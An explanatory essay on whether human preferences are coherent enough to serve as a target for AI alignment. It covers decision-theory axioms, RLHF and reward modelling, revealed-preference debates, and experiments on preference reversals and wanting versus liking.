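# Are human preferences coherent enough to be a target for AI?

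## What a preference is in decision theory and in AI training

A preference is a judgement that one option is more desirable, or more worth choosing, than another. Preferences are central to economics and to decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires should fit together in choice. They have become similarly central to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably act in accordance with human values. "Human values" is too vague to program, so alignment researchers usually substitute preferences, which they infer by asking people to compare options or by observing what people choose. They then train a system to satisfy those preferences.

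This procedure assumes that people have stable preferences. A system can learn how a patient ranks two treatments only if she has a ranking, and the ranking is of little use if it changes when a doctor describes the same treatments differently. Psychologists and behavioural economists have tested such assumptions for decades, mostly without AI in mind. The assumptions come from a formal theory of preference that alignment researchers adopted from economics.

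### The preference relation

Decision theorists build the theory on a single relation, weak preference. The expression A ≽ B means that a person finds A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent between them (A ~ B) if both hold. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) then adds two conditions that turn the relation into an ordering:

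- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Completeness rules out preferential gaps, which are pairs of options where a person neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. This seems a safer assumption for a choice between investment portfolios than for a choice between teaching two more people to read and enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Whether a person's preferences are complete depends largely on what a preference is. On the revealed preference view, popular among economists, a preference is whatever a person's choices show, so her preferences are automatically complete because she has to choose something. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and a person can choose without having formed such a judgement.

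The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences: those that more knowledge or reflection would resolve in exactly one way, those with several equally open resolutions, and those with no resolution. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. If there is exactly one way to resolve the gap, an AI system could discover her preference by asking further questions. If several resolutions are open, the questions would partly create her preference.

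The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose that a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She walks into a shop with A. The dealer gives her C for A and 10 cents, then B for C and 10 cents, then A for B and 10 cents. She now has the stamp she came with and has lost 30 cents, and the dealer can begin again. The argument assumes that she will pay for each swap whatever has happened before, which critics dispute. It also concerns what a rational person would do. Whether real people have complete and transitive preferences is an empirical question, and well-known examples suggest they sometimes do not.

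### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. A representation theorem gives the conditions under which a utility function exists. In the simplest case, with a finite set of options, one exists if and only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. If the preferences have no gaps or cycles, one can line up the options from worst to best, let ties share a place, and number the places. Numbers can't represent preferences that have gaps or cycles, because any two numbers can be compared and their order never cycles.

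The theorem shows that someone whose ranking obeys the axioms chooses as if she were maximising a number, called utility. Utilities are assigned to options to represent her existing ranking, so the theorem does not show that she calculates anything or that her brain contains such a quantity.

Numbers of this kind, called ordinal utilities, show only the order of the outcomes, so averaging them makes no sense. For example, a gamble with an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. But if 5 is the highest number, replacing it with 10 leaves the order unchanged and raises the second gamble's average to 5, which makes the second look better.

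To handle risk, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) used preferences between lotteries to measure how far apart options are. For example, a traveller might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok gets 3/4 if she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, and a scale from 1 to 5 would put Bangkok at 4. Because the scale is arbitrary, the numbers can't be compared between people. Two travellers can have identical numbers even if one loves Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad of the three. Any system that pools many people's judgements into one scale has the same limitation.

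The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem adds continuity and independence to the axioms of completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if someone ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence requires that she ignore whatever two lotteries have in common when she compares them. If her preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms, one can represent her as maximising expected utility, the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

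Many people violate independence in a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In one version, they prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so independence requires the same choice in both cases. No expected utility function can reproduce both preferences, yet many who hold both see nothing irrational in them.

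### How AI systems learn from comparisons

The best-known use of preferences in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a pipeline that begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers then collect human comparisons, train a reward model on them, and optimise the language model against the reward model.

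Annotators, who are paid to compare or rate outputs, supply the comparisons. The language model produces two answers to the same prompt and the annotator marks the better one. If the user is panicking about a presentation, one answer might tell him bluntly to practise and stop overthinking, while the other acknowledges his stress before giving much the same advice. Few people could write down a rule for which answer is better and by how much, but most can pick one. Some datasets also allow ties. In *RENEW* (2026), which applies the method to an AI system's model of its environment, the label is 0 or 1 depending on which of two options the judge prefers, and 0.5 if she likes them equally. This scheme has no label for a preferential gap, so a judge who cannot compare the two options has to pick one or call it a tie.

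The reward model is a second model that learns to give every answer a numerical score, r. Developers usually connect scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Here P(A ≻ B) is the probability that the annotator prefers A. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about a 73% chance that the annotator prefers A, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

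Training improves the reward model's initially poor scores. For each recorded comparison, the developer computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If that probability was 73%, the penalty is 0.31. If it was 27%, the penalty is 1.31. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty, which raises the scores of answers annotators chose and lowers the scores of those they rejected.

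In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Lambert explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, and a language model that optimises a proxy too hard gets worse. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula.

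The Bradley–Terry model assumes the axioms of the previous section. It gives every answer a score, so any two answers are comparable and preferences cannot form a cycle. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out, this restricts RLHF to transitive preferences that can be expressed with a single number per answer. The formula also requires more than transitivity. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each score difference is about 1, so A scores about 2 more than C and the model requires that they choose A over C 88% of the time. Suppose instead that they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each by the same majority. The best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score, as it would if people liked them equally, and the cycle looks like noise in the data.

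The formula is still useful despite these problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, in which the score reflects whatever aspects of an answer the judge happened to respond to in the sample. On that reading, a reward model can predict choices well among answers like those in the data, but its scores for very different answers are guesses.

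### How much of training still rests on human comparisons

RLHF no longer covers most of what developers do to a language model after its initial training on text. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert divides this later work into three methods, which are fine-tuning on example answers, preference training (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last suits tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. He sees preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists AI feedback and task verifiers, as well as human annotators and expert raters, as sources of preference labels.

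Leading developers still train on preferences. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning" in the training corpus, a phrase that does not specify how many of the labels came from humans. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, modern models "depend critically on human supervision in the training loop". The agenda calls for research on this dependence, so it is not a neutral estimate. Developers evidently still use human comparisons, but it is uncertain how much of post-training these make up.

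Using an AI judge doesn't change the question much, because someone still has to decide what the judge should count as better, and a reward model trained on its verdicts still reduces them to one score per answer. Verifiable rewards are different, because a proof or a program can be correct regardless of what anyone prefers.

### How AI systems infer preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses actions instead of comparisons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each moment, and the system searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes a person's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. If a driver regularly takes a longer road to avoid the motorway, the system may infer that motorway driving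 has negative reward for her. This inference requires assuming that her behaviour approximately maximises the sum of her rewards over time.

"Approximately" needs a precise meaning too, since nobody always picks the best option. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability that a person makes choice c is proportional to exp(β · E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability that she takes the best option approaches 1. If two options differ in expected utility by 1, she takes the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

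The formula makes two assumptions. The first is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that if a person is twice as likely to choose A as B, she remains twice as likely to do so when C is added to the options. The second is that every departure from the best choice is random. A person who errs in the same direction each time violates this assumption, and the system will infer a preference from her mistake.

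### The preferentist approach

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) group the assumptions behind these methods under the name "preferentism", a term they borrowed from the philosophy of welfare. They divide it into four theses.

1. Human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
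2. Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system that serves one person should act so as to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. An AI system that serves several people should act so as to maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

The first thesis describes people and the second sets a standard for rational agents, while the third and fourth concern what an AI system should do. One can accept some and reject others. For example, a researcher might think that people are poor maximisers and still want AI to satisfy their preferences as far as anyone can identify them. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of the theses. They reject all four as general principles, and object that the third treats preferences as "static,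 complete, acontextual, and asocial". They would rather align each AI system with standards that fit its social role.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, gives some idea of how common the approach is. The researchers started with four highly cited papers on language model assistants and learning from human feedback. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, sorted them by citation count, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines "value" and whether it treats values as preferences or as principles.

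They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Of the papers, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% worked from principles. Some form of utility maximisation was used in 87%, and 91% did not specify any group of people whose values the system should follow. OpenAI's 2022 report on training models to follow instructions, one of the more explicit papers in the sample, described its target as the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's own labellers and researchers.

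Smart and colleagues' sampling method probably raises these percentages, because papers that cite the founding work on RLHF are likely to use RLHF, and the reviewers acknowledge that utility maximisation is inherent to that method. Some of the questions were also hard to answer consistently. The readers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles and 75% on whether it defined value, but only 51% on whether it treated values as static or changing. The finding that 53% of papers treat values as static therefore deserves little weight. The finding that preferences predominate in this branch of the literature is much better supported.

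### What a preference-based target requires

An AI system can learn people's preferences and act on them only if those preferences meet several conditions. Some are axioms of decision theory, and others are assumptions researchers make when they apply it.

- The same answer to equivalent questions. A person's ranking should not depend on whether she chooses between two options, prices them or rates them (procedure invariance), or on which of several accurate wordings she reads (description invariance). Otherwise the developer's choice of questionnaire partly determines what the system learns.
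- Completeness and transitivity. Without them no utility function represents the ranking, and a reward model will fit one anyway.
- Independence from context. The ranking of two options should not depend on what else is on offer. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* give an exact version for choices from menus. An option that a person picks from a large menu must remain among her picks when the menu shrinks around it, and if she picks two options as equally good from a small menu, a larger menu that includes both must not separate them. Her choices fit a single complete and transitive ranking if and only if they pass both tests. A related requirement, preferential independence, applies to attributes: how she ranks levels of one attribute, such as an answer's length, should not depend on the level of another, such as its difficulty.
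- Stability. The preferences that a system learned last year should still be the person's preferences when it acts on them, and the system's own influence should not be what changed them.
- Separability from belief and error. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may not mind getting wet, may expect a dry day, or may have forgotten it. His choice is the same in all three cases, and only the first tells a system anything about how he feels about rain.

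Few researchers who study the matter closely expect people to satisfy the whole list. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including members of the UK institute, deny that human values are a "context-free, coherent, and unchanging target for optimisation". They add that the distortions psychologists have found in comparative judgement also enter the feedback used to train AI systems.

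The conditions are largely separate, though, so someone can fail one and still meet the others. A person can have a complete and transitive ranking of careers at twenty and a different one at forty. Another person may never have been able to rank two careers, and may say so every year, however the question is worded. The failures also call for different repairs. A system can represent a gap by leaving the two options unranked, handle change by asking again, and supply the right facts to a person who chose badly because she had the wrong ones. A ranking that reverses with the wording of the question is harder to deal with, because asking again in new words may only produce another answer, with nothing in the answers to show which one to act on.

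## Choosing, wanting, liking and judging better

A smoker who is trying to quit may light a cigarette because she craves it, get little pleasure from it, and believe she would be better off without it. Whether she prefers smoking depends on which of these counts as her preference. Economists have mostly studied the choice, philosophers the judgement, and psychologists the craving and the pleasure.

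The conditions for a preference-based target mean something different in each case. Choices are coherent if they fit a single ranking. Judgements are coherent if the person has reached a verdict on every pair of options and the verdicts fit together, which is a stricter test. The axioms also allow a person's choices, judgements and pleasures to each form a coherent ranking while the three rankings disagree.

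### Preference as choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to free economics from utility, a quantity that nobody knew how to measure. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) recounts how he tried to derive the standard theory of consumer demand from observable choices alone. His main condition was that someone who buys basket A when she could afford B never buys B when she could afford A. Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of purchases in 1950 and showed that anyone who satisfies it behaves as if she had a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases, which made Samuelson's approach a way to calculate the utility he had tried to eliminate.

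The approach appeals to economists because they have far more data on what people buy than on what people think. After fitting a utility function to past purchases, they can also predict what a consumer will buy at prices she has never faced.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, separate two claims that are both called revealed preference. The first is that economists should use only choices as evidence, though someone who accepts this can still think that choices are evidence of something in the chooser's mind. The second, which is the one philosophers dispute, is that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choices.

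One problem for revealed preference theory is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that she prefers eating wasabi to leaving it will predict her next meal badly. To infer her preference from her choice, we need to know what she believed. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that economists can accept "a limited mentalism" about options while still treating preferences as patterns of choice. On this approach, Sam chose to eat what she took to be avocado cream. The reply works, but it gives up part of the theory's appeal, because nobody can see from Sam's behaviour what she took the paste to be.

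Critics also complain that the theory makes explanations circular. If a preference for vegetarian food is just a pattern of choosing it, the preference can't cause someone to order the falafel. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can work by bringing many separate facts under one pattern, such as a year of lunch choices under a single utility function, even if it doesn't identify a cause.

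### The guest and the last apple

Even if preferences are only patterns of choice, someone has to decide which patterns are consistent. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that no one can do this by looking at the choices alone. He imagines a dinner guest who, out of politeness, doesn't take the last apple from a fruit basket, but would have taken one if there had been two.

An observer who records only her choices sees her take an apple when there are several options, but take nothing when the only alternative is that same apple. The standard test of consistency forbids rejecting the apple just because other options were removed. Yet her behaviour is not confused. Sen concludes that one can call choices consistent or inconsistent only by reference to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

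In another of his examples, a man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered him tea or cocaine. He learns something about his host from the extra option, so having tea there is no longer the same to him. The guest is following a rule of manners and the tea drinker is responding to information, but both have a sensible reason to let the menu affect their choice.

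Economists can repair the theory by including the rule of manners in it. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) proposes listing the options that a norm forbids on each menu. A person's choice then has to be at least as good, by her own ranking, as every permitted option, rather than every available one. When there is one apple, the norm forbids the guest from taking it, so leaving it doesn't show that she dislikes apples. She can consistently prefer an apple to nothing in both cases.

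This restores consistency only after someone has supplied the norm, which is close to conceding Sen's point. The framework also puts almost no limit on what a norm may forbid, so a modeller could make any behaviour look consistent by supposing that a norm ruled out everything the person did not choose. The norm is informative only if it comes from knowledge of the person or her society.

Choices may not show which norm or motive was behind them either. In Dietrich and List's version of the story, the guest takes the medium apple from a basket of three, and takes the small one when the large one is gone. She may be following a rule of politeness, she may want the other guests to think well of her, or she may simply care about not taking the biggest apple on offer. All three motives produce the same choices at dinner. Her account of her reasons might help to distinguish them, and so might her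 behaviour when nobody is watching, since a guest who only wants approval would then take the large apple.

### Preference as a judgement

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, thinks that preferences are judgements. *What Preferences Really Are* (Angner, 2018), which criticises his view, summarises it as the claim that preferences are "total subjective comparative evaluations". On this view, preferences are comparative because they rank options against each other, subjective because they concern the options as the person understands them, and total because they take into account everything the person considers relevant.

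The last requirement departs from ordinary speech. Someone might say she would prefer to stay at home but has promised to visit her uncle. If she goes because of the promise, in Hausman's sense she prefers going, since her preference already takes the promise into account. Such a preference need not be in her interest and may rest on a whim or a mistake.

This view makes coherence very demanding. To have a complete and transitive set of total judgements, a person would have to settle how every consideration weighs against every other, for every pair of options she might face. Hausman doesn't think anyone manages this. He treats the axioms as an idealisation that can be close enough to the truth in a narrow setting, such as a buyer's choice from a shortlist of cars. Angner rejects the account and doubts that economists need an explicit definition of preference.

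Dietrich and List defend the more general position, called mentalism, that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind. Their opponents, the behaviourists, regard both as convenient ways to redescribe behaviour. Dietrich and List compare preferences to electrons, which physicists accept as real because their best theories require them, although nobody observes an electron directly. They argue that economists should provisionally accept preferences and beliefs for the same reason, since the best theories of economic decision-making require them, unless there are separate reasons to doubt those theories. Even if this argument succeeds, a person's real preferences could be much less orderly than a utility function, because Dietrich and List allow that a theory may depict mental states in a simplified way.

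Thoma objects that mentalism may require preferences to be more specific than people's actual attitudes. In an example of hers that Beck discusses, a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist has to rank options as specific as tea before an important meeting and coffee on a quiet day. The woman may never have formed an attitude towards options that specific, even though she likes the taste of coffee and sometimes wants to stay calm.

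In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma therefore recommends that economists ascribe preferences only to capture patterns of choice, and then ask which mental states best explain those patterns. She expects the explanation will usually involve partial evaluations, such as liking coffee, rather than total ones. If she is right, people have stable attitudes to features of options, but the economist adds the ranking of whole options.

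Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, rejects both sides' descriptions. He takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many causal bases. A shopper and a committee might both be disposed to choose the cheaper of two suppliers, the shopper from habit and the committee because of its voting rules. This would explain why economists rarely commit to a view of what preferences are, since their models work whatever produces the disposition. Beck thinks mentalists can have the same advantage. If a mental state counts as a preference because of its role in producing choices, an economist can ascribe it without knowing how the brain carries out that role.

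The dispute affects what an AI system would have to learn. If preferences are dispositions to choose, a system that could predict a smoker's choices in every circumstance would have a complete model of her preferences. But if preferences are judgements about what is better, the same system might still fail to model her judgement that she should stop smoking.

### Wanting and liking

The smoker can also crave a cigarette without enjoying it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward, from "liking", the pleasure it gives, and has found that they depend on partly separate brain systems.

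Much of his evidence comes from rats, which cannot report pleasure but make recognisable faces. They lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape at something bitter, much as human babies do. In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), Berridge and Terry Robinson describe using a toxin on rats to destroy nearly all the neurons that supply dopamine, a chemical messenger, to the brain regions concerned. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do. They seemed to like the sugar as much as ever, although they no longer tried to get food.

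Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues found the reverse pattern in 2003. Mice with unusually high levels of dopamine pursued a sweet reward more eagerly than ordinary mice, but their faces showed no greater pleasure in the taste.

These experiments were on rodents, and the researchers inferred pleasure indirectly, from the animals' facial expressions. "Wanting" in Berridge's sense is also more basic than a considered desire to finish a degree or move house. In everyday life people mostly want what they like, and addiction is the best-known exception. Still, if wanting and liking can separate at all, how hard someone pursues a thing is not a reliable measure of how much she enjoys it.

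### Decision utility and experienced utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew a related distinction between two kinds of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which economists infer from her behaviour. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while it is happening, which is closer to what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in the eighteenth century. Researchers can estimate experienced utility by asking people how they feel from moment to moment and adding up the answers.

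In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested whether people choose the less painful of two experiences. They asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at about 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree, which made it less unpleasant but still unpleasant. Some students had the short trial first and others the long one. The researchers then told the students they would have to repeat one of the trials and let them choose which. About 69% chose the long one.

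The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and half a minute more, so it was worse by the sum of momentary feelings. Kahneman and his colleagues suggest that people judge a past episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. The students' choices matched their memories of the trials rather than what they felt during them.

The students did not necessarily choose wrongly. A student might reasonably accept some extra discomfort in return for a better ending or a less unpleasant memory. Sen's point applies here too, because their choice is a mistake only if we assume they were trying to minimise total pain.

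### What Twitter users engaged with and what they asked for

The difference between these notions matters in practice for recommender systems, which select posts or videos for each user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many papers in this field treat recommendation as showing people whatever they are most likely to engage with, presuming that this is what they find most rewarding.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested the presumption in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited about 800 Twitter users in the United States and used a browser extension to collect two sets of tweets for each user. One set came from the top of the user's normal feed, which Twitter's algorithm ranked largely by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and retweets. The other was the most recent tweets from accounts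 the user followed. Participants rated tweets from both sets and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, so engagement did carry some information about what they wanted. But they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected, and said those tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38%.

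The researchers also re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted. The new ranking contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers, because users tended to ask for less material from the other side. Stated wishes have weaknesses too. A user may say she wants less outrage because that seems the respectable answer, or she may mean it and click on the outrage anyway. The audit shows that clicks and stated wishes diverge for political content, but a developer still has to decide which to follow.

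### What each AI method measures

A recommender system trained on engagement measures choices, most of which people make in a second or less with little thought. These choices probably reflect what people want better than what they like or would judge best after consideration. Inverse reinforcement learning also measures choices, so it has Sen's problem. If a system only ever observed the dinner guest declining the last apple, it would infer that she does not care for apples.

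RLHF measures judgements. An annotator who compares two answers usually has no use for either, and is judging which would be better for someone else according to the developer's instructions. Such a judgement is often narrower than a preference in Hausman's sense. If she is instructed to choose the less harmful answer, she may choose one and still prefer the other, all things considered, because it is more useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise developers for treating judgements about a particular norm as all-things-considered preferences.

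Ratings from a chatbot's own users come closer to measuring liking, but a rating given at the end of a conversation depends on memory, as the students' choices did. None of these methods measures experienced utility. To measure that, a developer would have to ask people how they feel while they are using the system.

These differences don't show in the mathematics. Researchers have applied the Boltzmann formula to people's actions, comparisons, stated goals and even the sentences they say, and in each case the result is a utility function. Two systems could therefore learn different utility functions for the same smoker, one from her purchases and one from her answers to a questionnaire, and both could be accurate.

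## Whether rankings survive a change of question or wording

The smoker's purchases and questionnaire answers can disagree because they measure different things. Getting different rankings from two questions about the same thing is a more serious problem for a preference-based target. It violates procedure invariance if the questions use different methods, such as choosing between options and pricing them, and description invariance if they differ only in wording.

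A utility function gives each option a single number, so the ranking it implies must stay the same when the question or the wording changes. If one flight has a higher number than another, a traveller should choose it, be willing to pay more for it and give it a higher rating. The number also can't depend on whether the airline describes the flight as 90% likely to arrive on time or 10% likely to arrive late. If her ranking did depend on the question or the wording, an economist would need a separate utility function for each, and would have to decide which one represented her preferences.

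Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, compares procedure invariance with weighing. Two objects come out in the same order whether we compare them on a pan balance or weigh each one on a sliding scale. Choosing between options is like using the balance and pricing each one is like using the scale, but choosing and pricing often produce different rankings.

### The safe bet and the long shot

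The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suspected that people attend to different features of a gamble when they choose and when they name a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets such as these:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

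The two bets have almost the same expected value: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 for the safe bet and 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94 for the long shot. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should choose it and price it higher. But many people chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot, which is a preference reversal.

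In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates made imaginary choices between a safe bet and a long shot, spent about an hour on other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet. They chose the safe bet about half of the time, but in 83% of those cases they later asked more for the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they later asked more for the safe bet only 6% of the time. Of the students, 127 asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Indifference does not seem to explain these reversals, because 65% of the students never described a preference as slight, and they felt as strongly about the choices they later reversed as about the others.

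The second experiment used buying prices. People usually ask more for a bet they own than they would pay to get it, and in the first experiment the selling prices for long shots had averaged $3.56 above expected value. Buying prices were much closer to expected value, and reversals became less common. Even so, 46 of 66 students reversed in the predicted direction at a higher rate than in the opposite one. This experiment also used 49 varied pairs of bets, which made it possible to see what influenced each answer. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safe bet did. The size of the losses made no difference to which bet they priced higher. The size of the prizes affected prices but had almost no effect on choices.

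Lichtenstein and Slovic designed the third experiment to rule out carelessness. They individually tested 14 students, who played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. Each student answered every question three times and was reminded of his earlier answers before the third. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter drew a random offer for each bet and bought the bet at that amount if the offer matched or exceeded the student's price. A student who asked too much could therefore miss a sale he wanted, and one who asked too little could sell for less than the bet was worth to him. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least once, and two of them stood by their answers after the experimenter explained the inconsistency.

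The two psychologists then repeated the study at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. In one pair, the safe bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24, while the long shot offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Each chip was worth 25 cents, and both bets paid 9 chips on average. Of the people who chose the safe bet, 87% asked a higher price for the long shot.

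### What a reversal implies

Suppose a student chooses the safe bet, but prices it at $3.80 and the long shot at $5. If procedure invariance holds, his price for a bet is the sum of money that he finds exactly as good as the bet. His answers then fit together as follows:

$3.80 ~ safe bet ≻ long shot ~ $5

By transitivity, he prefers $3.80 to $5. He presumably prefers more money to less, so either his preferences form a cycle or his prices don't reflect how he ranks the bets against money.

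If the student acts on all his answers, a dealer could exploit him under either explanation. The dealer sells him the long shot for $5, lets him swap it for the safe bet, and buys that back for $3.80, leaving him $1.20 poorer with neither bet. But if he only misprices the bets, his choices may still follow a consistent ranking, whereas no utility function can represent choices that form a cycle.

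Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the explanations in 1990 by adding a third option, a fixed sum of cash. They looked at people who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot and whose two prices lay on either side of the cash sum, as the student's would if the sum were $4.50. These people had also chosen between the cash and each bet, which allowed the following diagnoses:

| Choices involving the cash | Cause of the reversal |
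|---|---|
| Long shot over cash, cash over safe bet | Intransitive choices |
| Cash over both bets | Long shot overpriced |
| Both bets over cash | Safe bet underpriced |
| Safe bet over cash, cash over long shot | Both bets mispriced |

For example, if the student prices the long shot at $5 but would rather have $4.50 than play it, he has overpriced it by the standard of his own choices. Slovic reports that participants reversed their preferences in 40% to 50% of cases. Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot was the main cause, accounting for nearly two-thirds of the reversals.

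*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) gives two reasons for caution about this diagnosis. The payment scheme rewarded participants only for putting their prices in the right order, so they had no reason to get the amounts right. A fixed cash sum can also miss intransitive choices. For example, if someone's choices form a cycle only when the sum is between £7 and £8, an experiment that offers £6 will not detect it.

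Their own experiment therefore used a range of sums. They offered 101 people a safe bet with a 70% chance of £15 and a long shot with a 30% chance of £40. Each person chose four times between each bet and every whole-pound sum from £4 to £12, with other questions in between. If someone usually preferred the bet to £7 but preferred £8 to the bet, the bet was worth about £7.50 to them. Each person also chose directly between the two bets eight times. The values inferred this way contradicted the person's usual choice between the bets for only 10 of the 101 people.

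When Loomes and Pogrebna asked people to state their prices instead, strong reversals returned. People priced both kinds of bet above the values their choices implied. Their answers were highly regular within each type of task, so they seem to have had fairly consistent ways of choosing and pricing, but the two gave different results. This supports the 1990 conclusion that most reversals come from the change of question.

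### Compatibility and prominence

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price an attractive bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. The safe bet's $4 needs only a small adjustment, because the bet almost always pays. The long shot's $16 needs a large one, and people adjust too little. One participant defended his price for a long shot by pointing out that it was less than half the prize, although his chance of winning was much less than half. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the prize influences their choices less than their prices.

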